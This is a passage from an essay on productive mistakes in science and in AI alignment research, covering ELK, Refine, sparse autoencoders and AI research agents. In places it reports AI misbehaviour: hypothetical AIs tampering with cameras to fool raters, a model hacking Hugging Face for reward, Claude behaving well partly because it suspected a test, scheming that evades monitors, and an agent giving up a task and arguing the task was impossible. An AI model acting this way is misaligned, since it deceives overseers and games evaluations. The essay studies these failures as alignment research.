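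Speed might be a sign of coming success rather than a cause of it. An applicant whose reviewers ask for one small change can resubmit quickly and will probably win soon. The results held when Yin and colleagues left out revised versions of the same application, which weakens this explanation, but a laboratory with more staff could also write new applications faster. Some of those who never succeeded may have left for a job they preferred. Yin and colleagues also inferred the scientists' memory, which determines the outcome in their model, from patterns in the results.

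The model also assumes that the applicant knows the score of every part, so she can always "localise" the error, in Wimsatt's terms. This is often the hardest step in learning from a wrong hypothesis. Real applicants receive comments from reviewers, which Azoulay and colleagues say vary widely in quality at the NIH.

The finding about speed gives some support to the idea that a field should make more mistakes, faster. But in the model, the applicants who get stuck change *more* between attempts, because they keep throwing away parts that were already good.

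### The cost of changing topic

A scientist whose hypothesis fails badly enough may have to move to another subject. In research published in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues measured how far scientists moved from their earlier work and found a "pivot penalty": the further the move, the less impact the new work had.

The benefits of a pivot may take longer to appear, a rival explanation raised in The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the research. The reviewer praised the data but thought the benefits of pivoting needed more attention, and suggested that changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pattern. The reviewer also questioned basing the analysis on journals instead of fields.

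Another possibility is that scientists who change discipline lose their reputation and contacts, so people cite them less even if their work is equally good. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines applicants to PhD programmes, who have little reputation to lose. Those who wanted to change discipline were less likely to get in. A recommendation from someone who published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, although the evidence is only suggestive.

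The students who changed discipline and were admitted were less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptionally successful work. If admissions committees had merely been prejudiced against them, we would expect the few they admitted to do better than their classmates. At least part of the penalty seems to come from a real lack of training in the new subject.

HHMI investigators seem to be an exception, since they changed topics more than the prize winners and had more success. But they were unusually accomplished, chose when to move and had years of secure funding in which to learn. Their advantage took four or five years to appear, which also partly supports the reviewer's concern about timing.

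Some failures carry this penalty, but historical stories tend to leave it out. The penalty probably matters less when a scientist can replace a wrong hypothesis and stay with the same problem, as Grijns did, already knowing about the chickens and the rice.

### Riskier experiments and published failures

Individual scientists therefore have good reasons to stay close to what they know, but a field in which everyone does so may miss a great deal. In *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tried to estimate how much biomedicine misses because of this caution. They treated knowledge as a network of molecules, linking two molecules if they appeared together in a document, and modelled science as a series of experiments that gradually uncover these links.

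A strategy in this model is a way of choosing the next pair of molecules to test. A cautious scientist picks well-studied molecules that are close together in the network, and an adventurous one picks obscure or distant ones. Rzhetsky and colleagues used millions of articles to work out which strategies scientists had followed over 30 years. They then tried thousands of others on a supercomputer and counted how many experiments each needed, according to UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015).

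Scientists became more cautious as their fields matured, even though the most efficient strategies became riskier. Rzhetsky and colleagues concluded that caution probably helps scientists' careers but slows discovery, especially in mature fields. They also found that a field encouraging riskier experiments would move faster if scientists published more of their failures.

A smaller example shows how publishing failures prevents repeated tests. Suppose there are 100 possible links, 10 of them real, and a different laboratory runs each experiment. If laboratories publish every result, nobody tests the same link twice. If they publish only their successes, each one chooses at random from all the unconfirmed links, including many that others have already tested without success.

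| | Average experiments if all results are public | Average experiments if only successes are public |
|---|---|---|
| To find the first five links | 46 | 63 |
| To find the other five | 46 | 211 |
| Total | 92 | 274 |

Publishing failures saves about a quarter of the work in the first half of the search and more than three quarters in the second half, because by then most of the links that look untested have already failed.

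How well these estimates apply to real science depends on several assumptions. Two molecules may appear in the same article for trivial reasons. The model counts a cheap test the same as a five-year trial, and a minor link the same as the discovery of insulin. Like Zollman's model, it leaves out failures that lead someone to a new idea, so it would count Gamow's diamond code only as a wasted experiment.

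The network also has a form of survivorship bias, since it contains only published links. The distant links that scientists reported were probably more likely to work than the ones they never tried, so the simulation may make adventurous choices look safer than they are. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* finds that scientists connect only a small percentage of the known facts about compounds, genes and diseases, and mentions lack of resources, lack of interest and negative results as possible reasons. If negative results are the main reason, scientists may have avoided distant pairs because they had learned that these rarely work.

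A companion study by three of the same researchers found that articles reporting new links received more citations on average than articles repeating known ones, though their citation counts varied more. Scientists still studied known links six times as often as new ones. UChicago Medicine notes that the citation advantage applies to innovative work only if it is published. A risky experiment that produces nothing may never become an article, so citations may also be an incomplete record of failure.

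Rzhetsky says that concentrating on a small part of the network works for new fields, where many experiments succeed. The model is therefore a poor argument for riskier choices in a young field like AI alignment. The case for publishing failures is stronger, because unknowingly repeating someone else's failed experiment is wasteful at any stage of a field's development.

A published failure can still mislead people if the test was bad. In the model, a link that fails a test does not exist, so scientists can safely rule it out. Real tests can miss things that are there, as Palmer's stain missed the bacteria that cause ulcers. Scientists who publish a negative result should describe the test in enough detail for others to judge what it could have missed.

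## What alignment research has learned from its failed proposals

Some alignment researchers publish their failed proposals together with the arguments that defeated them. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), works mainly this way. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of an algorithm for training an AI to do what people want and trying to think of a plausible story in which the AI ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. One such story is enough to rule the algorithm out, even if it is unlikely to come true. He also rules out an algorithm if it makes the AI much less useful than a rival trained without precautions, because someone would build the rival.

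Christiano adopted this high standard partly because it is quick to apply. It is easier to think of one way an algorithm could fail than to predict how it will usually behave, and nobody can yet test a proposal on the much more powerful systems that worry him. He put the chance of finding a proposal that survives at 25–50%. Unlike the teacher in Angluin's equivalence queries, who knows the right answer, he has to find counterexamples to his own proposals without knowing it.

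### From human feedback to imitative generalisation

Christiano began with a simple proposal based on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show if it takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI chooses the plan it expects them to like best. In his failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan that secretly takes control of the cameras and makes them show something better than any real outcome. The raters approve because they can see only the video.

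In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano refers to a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get reward. In 2021 he did not know whether or when AI systems would do this sort of thing.

The raters in the first proposal don't know enough, so the second proposal, iterated amplification, gives them AI assistants. Someone who can't judge the plans for a large building might ask one assistant to check the wiring and another to check the drains. Each assistant can divide its job further, until the pieces are simple enough for a person to check. Developers then train a new AI to do what the whole team did, and use copies of it as the next set of assistants.

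This fails if some of the AI's knowledge can't be divided up. The AI may have arrived at its model of the world by testing an enormous number of candidates against a vast amount of video. The assistants can't repeat that search or split it into checkable pieces, so they can't tell the raters what the model implies about events off camera. Developers will fall behind their competitors if they refuse to use the model, but using it brings back the original problem.

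Imitative generalisation, the third proposal, is meant to avoid models that people can't understand. Developers search only among models that a person can use, perhaps with help, and choose one that seems plausible and lets the person predict the videos. But suppose the best model describes the world as atoms and reads the video directly from the atoms in the camera's memory. Such a model could predict every pixel without mentioning burglars. A statement such as "this group of atoms is a burglar" would make the model longer without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out, and people would have no way to ask about burglars.

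When Christiano examined this story, he found it was impossible, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer. But the difficulty came back when he imagined a simpler model whose concepts were still foreign to people. Checking the story was important because a false counterexample can eliminate the right answer, as with the halving algorithm.

Christiano found the specific fault in each proposal. The first was in the raters' knowledge, the second in the assumption that assistants can divide up any task, and the third in the gap between the AI's concepts and people's. Each new proposal addressed the fault in the last and kept much of the rest. Geneticists used their false models of the chromosome in a similar way, except that Christiano's counterexamples were imaginary.

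However, the sequence was not especially fast. In a comment on *My research methodology*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised much the same objection to iterated amplification in about 2016, using the example of translation by people who each know only one of the two languages. He asked what had changed to make the objection convincing. Christiano replied that he had always been able to imagine ways the method might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought it might work without big changes. By early 2018 he believed it needed fundamentally new ingredients. He had also spent much of that period on more practical work, and he had needed many examples to see clearly what a safe system would have to do.

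A counterexample can be available for years before anyone understands how serious it is. Working on iterated amplification probably helped Christiano understand the objection, but he might have understood it sooner if he had taken it more seriously in 2016.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The difficulty these proposals left unsolved became a research problem of its own. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. People can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does. If the AI predicts that the camera will show a diamond only because a thief will tamper with the camera, then in some sense the AI knows about the thief. The problem, ELK for short, is how to train the AI to tell people what it knows.

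Developers could add a part to the AI, called a reporter, that answers questions using what the AI has worked out. They could train the reporter on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. The "direct translator" puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. The "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. The two agree in every easy case, and if people make mistakes in the training answers, the human simulator fits those answers better.

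ARC presents its method as a game between a builder, who proposes a strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a counterexample. The first four rounds went as follows.

| Strategy | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Train on questions that people can answer easily | The reporter says what a person watching would believe |
| Have one person try to fool the others, then supply the true answers | The reporter learns to check for every trick a person could think of, but no others |
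| Use AI assistants to teach people more about the world | The reporter knows everything people could learn at a reasonable cost, but nothing beyond that |
| Have people adopt the best predictive model that the developers can find | The model may have no concept of a diamond, so people can't use it to supply answers |

The second strategy is a repair that helps without solving the problem. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The person in control exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that copies the observer will give a wrong answer and be penalized in training. A reporter that checks all 100 will pass, but it will still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

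ARC also tried rewarding reporters for being simple or quick, so that training would favour the honest one, and found counterexamples to those proposals too. In *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective*, a researcher who worked on the problem describes most of the report's proposals as "potshots". The team thought one of them might well work. None did, but the failures gave them a much better idea of where the main difficulties were. By that account the proposals were sincere, productive mistakes, though the people who made them are also the ones judging their usefulness.

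The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited outside entries through *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample described so far. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. A prize meant that the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat the strategy, not that the strategy worked. Still, the published counterexamples saved entrants from repeating known failures. Other groups also took up the question, including EleutherAI, which writes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that the problem seems to capture a core difficulty in alignment.

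One objection to the builder/breaker method is that it discards good proposals. A commenter on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* worries that researchers who keep accommodating speculative dangers will end up in a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space". Suppose developers reward an AI for approaching a diamond. The AI might come to want the diamond or whatever produces the reward. A breaker will point to the second possibility and the builder will abandon the proposal, when they could have run experiments to find out which kinds of training lead to which result. The post's author replies that the builder can make that argument, and that researchers should return to a rejected idea if the alternatives look worse.

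That is a good reply if researchers do go back. But rejecting any proposal that could fail will push them towards strategies that work in every imaginable case, and such strategies may not exist. Christiano himself thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights and only experiments would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to go on at the same time.

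### What became of the problem

ARC hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards either a solution or a clear explanation of why the problem is hard. It has not announced a solution, and its work has moved a long way from the original question. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) is by an outside visitor who had found ELK philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on existing systems.

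The trouble with concepts led directly to the first change of direction. In late 2022 Christiano suggested that developers could look at the reasons for a prediction without translating them into human terms. The camera normally shows a diamond because there is a diamond in the room. If the AI predicts the same picture for a different reason, the developers should be suspicious, even if they can't say what the new reason is. To do this they would need a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. In the same period ARC published a paper on how to reason by assuming that things are independent until there is evidence otherwise, and it called this work central to its approach to ELK.

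By 2025 this work had led to a more specific goal, which was to use an understanding of an AI to estimate how often it will do something catastrophic. A developer could try the AI on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if the true rate is one in 10¹⁸, she would need about 10¹⁸ tries. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding the AI could reduce that number. Suppose she knows that a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions are all met, each with a chance of about one in a million. She can then estimate the three chances separately and multiply them, which takes about 3 million tries.

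ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, roughly the size of the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. For example, 10,000 random samples give a typical error of 1% of the outputs' standard deviation, so the algorithm has to match that in about the time those samples would take. No person needs to understand the explanation. ARC expects a method that matches sampling on every network to do far better than sampling on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

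The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has algorithms that compete with sampling on some mathematical problems, such as estimating how much of a space lies on the right side of several random cuts. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve its methods for small networks with random weights, which are very different from large trained models. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether a search for explanations would reliably explain scheming, in which an AI pretends to be aligned, if the scheming doesn't affect the AI's performance in training. Someone who has since rejoined ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now has much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions.

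Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work unnecessary. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He considers this an advantage of having a specific technical bet. It is also an improvement on ELK, where a strategy could remain in contention until someone thought of a counterexample.

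ELK's failed strategies do seem to have shaped ARC's later work. ARC kept the distinction between an AI that reports what it knows and one that reports what people would believe, but it largely gave up on using cleverer training data to get the first kind. ARC's plan still has the problem that a smarter AI can fool an imperfect monitor, which *Competing with sampling* mostly does not address. It is also unclear whether the new agenda began sooner because of ELK. A mathematician would have had less reason to ask how to beat random sampling without ELK's thought experiment about a diamond in a vault, but could still have asked it.

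In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He now doubts that researchers would learn how to fix the methods by watching them fail, because he thinks a model that tried to take over a government would be doing much the same thing as one that hacks a website for reward, only more capably. If he is right, such a failure would be very damaging and would teach researchers little that they don't already know.

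### Refine

In 2022 Shimi tried to increase the number of productive mistakes by running Refine, a three-month programme at Conjecture for people who might develop their own approaches to alignment. It was modelled on start-up incubators such as Y Combinator. According to Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), newcomers usually learned the field from an established researcher and picked up that researcher's assumptions. Those who worked alone got almost no feedback. Many people also wrongly believed that they had to master advanced mathematics or read all the earlier work first.

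Refine began with two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how researchers can know anything about alignment. Productive mistakes were the first topic, and the reading included *My research methodology*. The participants then spent ten weeks generating ideas, discussing them with Shimi and writing about them. In each discussion they examined the idea's assumptions, its limits and what was interesting about it as a mistake. If they saw no good way to continue with an idea, they wrote it up and started on another.

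The five participants were Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks to humanity's future, paid for the programme.

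Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, written a few weeks after the programme ended, he scored it 0 out of 5 on this goal. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

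He also reported several benefits. The participants published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, became more productive and met many other researchers. Several established researchers said that participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some of the feedback was negative. All five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and had found it more useful than what they would otherwise have done. One of Chin's posts, listed under *Refine* on the AI Alignment Forum, is titled "I missed the crux of the alignment problem the whole time", which suggests that at least one mistake was instructive.

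A cohort of five is too small to show whether the idea works. If each participant had a 20% chance of developing a radically different agenda, which would be an excellent rate, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Even with a 45% chance, one group in 20 would produce none. The cohort was also assessed very early, whereas the scientists with long, flexible funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute took four or five years to pull ahead of their peers.

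Refine also had no comparison group. The participants thought it was better than what they would otherwise have done, but they had chosen to apply and couldn't know how those three months would have gone without it. A fair test would find twice as many suitable applicants as places, choose half by lot and follow everyone for several years. Distinguishing a 20% success rate from a 5% one would require about 75 people in each group. That is probably too many for a field this small, but even a lottery among a few dozen applicants would be more informative than a single cohort.

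The target also didn't measure productive mistakes. A radically different agenda would have counted even if it was useless, while a wrong idea within an established approach would not have counted even if it helped everyone who used that approach. The result of 0 out of 5 is therefore weak evidence against Refine and even weaker evidence against Shimi's view that the field needs more productive mistakes.

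Shimi tried to work out what had gone wrong. He had advertised mostly in places where people already shared similar ideas, so he was unlikely to recruit a linguist or a sociologist. Most participants did well on the traits he thought an independent researcher needs, but all had at least one to improve. He also wished he had spent the early weeks teaching participants to find holes in existing ideas about alignment. These explanations are sensible, but he can't tell from one cohort which mattered. He could have found out more by changing one of these factors and running the programme again, but he had no plans for a second cohort.

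By then Shimi had come to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to somebody else. He thought that might be reasonable if there were decades to solve the problem, or for someone with no ideas of his own, but he had a plan and wanted to work on it. Some of Refine survived, since Shimi passed on his material about productive mistakes to the organisers of SERI MATS, a larger training programme. But he gives no example of a research result that came sooner because of Refine.

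### Sparse autoencoders

Critics tested Christiano's proposals and most of the ideas at Refine only by argument. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks can test their ideas on real systems, and one of their most popular methods, the sparse autoencoder, did badly in such a test.

A language model represents text as a list of thousands of numbers at each stage of its calculation. One number rarely means anything on its own, probably because the network stores more concepts than it has numbers. A tiny network with only two numbers might use (1, 0) for dogs, (−0.5, 0.87) for cats and (−0.5, −0.87) for cars. The first number is the same for cats and cars, so nobody can interpret it alone. But the three pairs point in different directions, so the network can tell them apart as long as it rarely needs all three at once.

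A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to find these directions, called features. It rebuilds each list of numbers, x, by adding together a few features from a long catalogue. In a basic version, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list, each f is the strength of one feature, and λ sets how heavily the autoencoder pays for using features. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and give it a label. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers turned it up, the model brought the bridge into almost everything it wrote. Many people hoped to find features for things like deception, which developers could then monitor.

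Google DeepMind had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders and released more than 400 of them for other researchers in 2024. In March 2025 its interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. The team had tried to use the autoencoders' features to detect harmful user requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. It compared these features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that multiplies each of the network's numbers by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

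The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector using a single feature could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. The team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders and suggested that the field had over-invested in them. It kept them as a tool because they had been fairly helpful for finding faults in poor datasets.

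The team traced part of the error to the autoencoder, which was losing information about harm. A probe that used the rebuilt numbers did worse than one that used the originals. Autoencoders trained specifically on conversations closed about half the gap, so part of the problem was that the ordinary ones had learned from the wrong kind of text.

The penalty on active features may explain some of the rest. A feature for words beginning with S should be active on "short". But if there is already a feature for "short", the autoencoder can reduce the penalty by encoding the S in that feature and leaving the general one off. Chanin and colleagues described this problem in 2024 as feature absorption. A monitor that relied on the general feature would miss such cases, and nobody could tell from the feature's label. There may also be a deeper problem, which is that networks may not store all their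 concepts as a set of separate directions.

Other results around that time were similar. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) compared features with simpler methods on more than 100 datasets and found no consistent advantage. The two studies share some authors, so they are not fully independent. Later in 2025, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al.) offered a way to reconcile the good and bad results. A developer who knows what she is looking for can collect examples and train a probe, but when she doesn't know, a catalogue of features may suggest where to look.

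Anthropic used features in roughly this way when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers looked for features that had become more active during training on tests of the model's behaviour, and some of them had to do with fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it suspected a test. Google DeepMind didn't abandon the method either, and released a new set of autoencoders and related tools in December 2025. Researchers are still asking basic questions about it. In May 2026 Goodfire, a company that studies the inside of AI models, published a paper called *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*

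Sparse autoencoders are probably the best example of a productive mistake in alignment research so far. Researchers sincerely hoped they would provide reliable monitors, a fairly severe test counted against that hope, and a narrower use survived. The test also changed what a large team worked on. But linear probes dated from about 2016, and researchers were applying sparse autoencoders to language models by 2023, so someone could have compared the two well before 2025. Until then, researchers had mostly judged sparse autoencoders by how well they reconstructed the network's activations and how sensible the features looked, and neither measure showed whether they worked better than probes.

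## How to run exploratory alignment research, and when mistakes cost too much

Google DeepMind's researchers could compare the performance of sparse autoencoders with that of a simpler method. Most conceptual proposals for alignment can't be compared this way, so people have to decide which ones deserve more work mainly by reading and arguing about them. In April 2022, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested a way to judge them in his post *Intuitions about solving hard problems* (also titled *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights*).

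### Should a proposal say what its big idea is?

Ngo thinks that anyone who has made an important breakthrough should usually be able to explain the insight behind it compellingly. Listeners should easily see that the insight would be a big one if it were true, even if they don't believe it. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration meets this standard. Ngo admits that there are exceptions, such as Alan Turing's imaginary computing machines, which might have looked like a complicated mess before anyone proved anything with them.

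Ngo went through eight ideas, most of them behind existing alignment proposals, and found none strong enough to solve the hard version of the problem. One was that people can oversee complicated work by dividing it up, as in iterated amplification. He argued that people already do this with anything complicated, so the hard part is working out how to divide the work, and he saw little progress on that. He asked researchers to state which part of a proposal is meant to overcome the main difficulty, or to say openly that the proposal will help only if alignment is fairly easy. He had spent a long time looking for that part in ELK. When he asked Christiano how ELK would deal with an AI whose concepts differ from people's, Christiano mainly answered that this might turn out to be easy.

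Ngo is strict because alignment differs from ordinary machine learning, where researchers can try loosely related algorithms and keep whichever scores best. He expects the training that makes an AI more capable to also push it towards misalignment. If so, a researcher who explores without a strong guiding idea is more likely to find a proposal with a flaw she can't spot than one without a flaw.

Shimi replied that the standard was too strict. He predicted that tracing any great discovery back far enough would reveal a crucial step that did not look like a big insight. A researcher who relied only on Ngo's test would have abandoned such steps early. Kepler's provisional model of Mars's orbit supports Shimi. A circle with its centre in a slightly unusual place is hardly a great insight, but Kepler needed it to find the ellipse. Gamow's diamond code, however, would have passed Ngo's test despite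 being wrong, because it was easy to see how much would follow if a text in a four-letter alphabet determined one in a 20-letter alphabet.

Ngo partly conceded. He said he was a fan of productive mistakes and mainly wanted researchers to make clear whether they thought they had an idea big enough to solve alignment or were just pursuing the best direction they could find. Shimi agreed that they should. Another commenter suggested using Ngo's test to judge claimed breakthroughs but not to choose what to work on. This seems right, because it is reasonable to demand a compelling insight before accepting a proposal, but too much to expect one before work on it begins.

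Researchers still have to choose among unpromising ideas. The commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* who raised survivorship bias also asked whether the good ideas that first looked like garbage had any quality people could have recognised at the time. Shimi's essay doesn't answer this. Research methods that suit open-ended science also may not suit alignment, where a failed idea has to help with one particular problem. Ngo's request helps a little, because a researcher who has to name the part of alignment her idea addresses will notice if there isn't one.

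*Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* gives stricter advice. It says that trying dumb ideas makes sense on a new problem, which may turn out to be easy, but that alignment is past that stage. It warns that researchers who try to get around the hard parts will spend years on ideas that leave the field no better off when they fail. This advice is sensible for people who already know which parts are hard, but researchers often learn that from a failed attempt, as Christiano did with iterated amplification.

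Eric Drexler, another commenter on Ngo's post, thought it was a mistake even to ask which part of a proposal solves the hard problem. He regards alignment as engineering, and engineers reached space by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. But rocket engineers could watch a rocket explode, find the fault and build another.

### Failures that come too late to learn from

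In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this works for alignment, humanity will probably survive, because people can usually fix the problems they see. He concludes that AI is most likely to kill everyone in cases where trial and error fails, so he wants researchers to concentrate on those cases.

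Trial and error fails if nobody notices the problem. Wentworth thinks training on human feedback makes problems more likely to go unnoticed, since it rewards an AI for whatever looks good to its human raters. Trial and error also fails if the first serious failure is irreversible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on alignment, has long argued that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a powerful enough misaligned AI would leave nobody able to try again.

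Even if Yudkowsky is right, people can learn a lot from experiments before the critical try, just as a surgeon can practise before an operation she has to get right the first time. Wentworth also treats trial and error as something that either works or doesn't, but researchers can make it work in more cases by exposing hidden problems, which is one aim of studying the inside of neural networks. Concentrating on the worst cases makes sense only if the work has a reasonable chance of helping in them.

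*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* explores whether developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar situations and carefully work towards one that always accepts it. Its author is not very hopeful, and thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

Practice helps more when it closely resembles the real task. An Anthropic researcher argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that developers have mostly had easy practice so far. People can still check what current models do by reading a record of their actions, and the misaligned models that researchers have caught tended to write their bad intentions into their reasoning. Once AI systems do things that people can't follow, developers will no longer be able to see a mistake, correct it and check again, so they will have to design a training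 process they trust without being able to check the result.

The Anthropic researcher suggests practising on model organisms, AI models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. Because the researchers put the fault there, they can tell whether a method has found or removed it. The fault is a deliberate error, and probably a useful one, but it is more like Mayo's capsule in a glass of water than a deliberately wrong hypothesis, because the researchers neither believe nor propose anything false about the model.

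Someone still has to judge whether a method that works on a planted fault will work on a natural one. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that people are systematically bad at such judgments. Science has usually survived bad judgment. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an ether, until later experiments and theories overturned the idea. But an overconfident safety assessment could lead a company to release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

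This is a strong argument against careless work with running systems, but a much weaker one against wrong ideas on paper. Christiano defeated a proposal with a hypothetical story about hacked cameras, which did no harm. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face.

A wrong idea on paper can do great harm if somebody relies on it. A flawed argument that an AI is safe, for example, becomes dangerous when a company releases the AI because of it. Alignment researchers can therefore try many ideas that turn out to be wrong, as long as they make very few mistakes when judging whether an AI is aligned.

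### Cheap attempts and expensive judgments

AI agents can now carry out research attempts for a few dollars an hour. Somebody still has to work out which attempts were mistakes, and this limits how much the agents can speed up a field.

Joe Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes three kinds of research by how people judge it:

- In "number go up" research, they check whether a measurement improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
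- In normal science, they also have to interpret experiments, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or check the mathematics.
- In conceptual research, they can only think about the work and argue about it, and they never get to see the answer. His examples include philosophy and the early papers on iterated amplification.

Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of judging conceptual research, because disagreements in fields like philosophy are widespread and last a long time. Alignment researchers also disagree about which work in their field is good.

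A conceptual claim can become testable later. In early 2024 the Anthropic researcher gave a 5–10% chance that the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, would produce catastrophic misalignment by itself. Developers have since trained much larger models without seeing this, and the researcher has lowered the estimate to 1–5%. Carlsmith hopes that AI systems will do a huge amount of testable alignment research, and that some of it will produce better ways to judge the rest. But he counts work as conceptual only if the tests come too late to help, so researchers can't wait for test results to judge that work.

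Two studies from 2026 show how much depends on the way results are judged. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents a problem on which progress could be scored. They chose ten known faults, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear, and three to five benchmarks for each. Five agents at a time, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train a fault out of a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training and was then scored. The agents could continue for up to 48 hours, and they tried 1,601 methods in total.

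For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time, after an average of 6.4 hours. That comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The best of about 150 noisy scores will also look better than it really is, so the results on the unseen benchmarks are more convincing.

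Variety seems to have mattered little. For one fault, 98% of the methods were versions of the same technique. The range of ideas stayed about the same or narrowed slightly as scores rose. When Chen and colleagues made agents propose more novel methods for two of the faults, the winning method did much better in a broader test of one fault but worse in a test of the other. A group apparently doesn't need many different approaches if it can measure success well, at least for faults that researchers have already studied.

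*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the same model on a task without a number to improve. The researchers took the main questions of two unpublished papers, gave an agent six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each, and asked some of the papers' original authors to review the results. The reviewers rejected both. The agents had done all the engineering, and their initial hypotheses resembled the human authors' own early ideas. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours.

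One agent had to design a detector that warns when new data differ from the data a model is suited to. It tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With about 110 hours left, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for comments. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own AI reviewer never accepted its paper, and the agent never started over. The quality of the AI reviewers is hard to judge, since a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

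Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and their reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The agents also had to submit a paper, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. However, a run with a different model on one of the questions showed most of the same weaknesses. The two studies also set different standards, since Chen and colleagues wanted an improvement on an untrained model and Kirgis and colleagues wanted a paper fit for a leading conference. Still, the agents in both studies could make mistakes quickly, and they made much better use of those mistakes when each attempt received a reliable score.

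Speeding up proposal writing helps less with conceptual work because the proposals are slow to judge. As a rough example, suppose a proposal takes one week to write and four weeks to judge. If AI agents cut the writing time to zero, the total falls from five weeks to four, or by a fifth. If judging took only an hour, the same change would cut the total from about a week to an hour.

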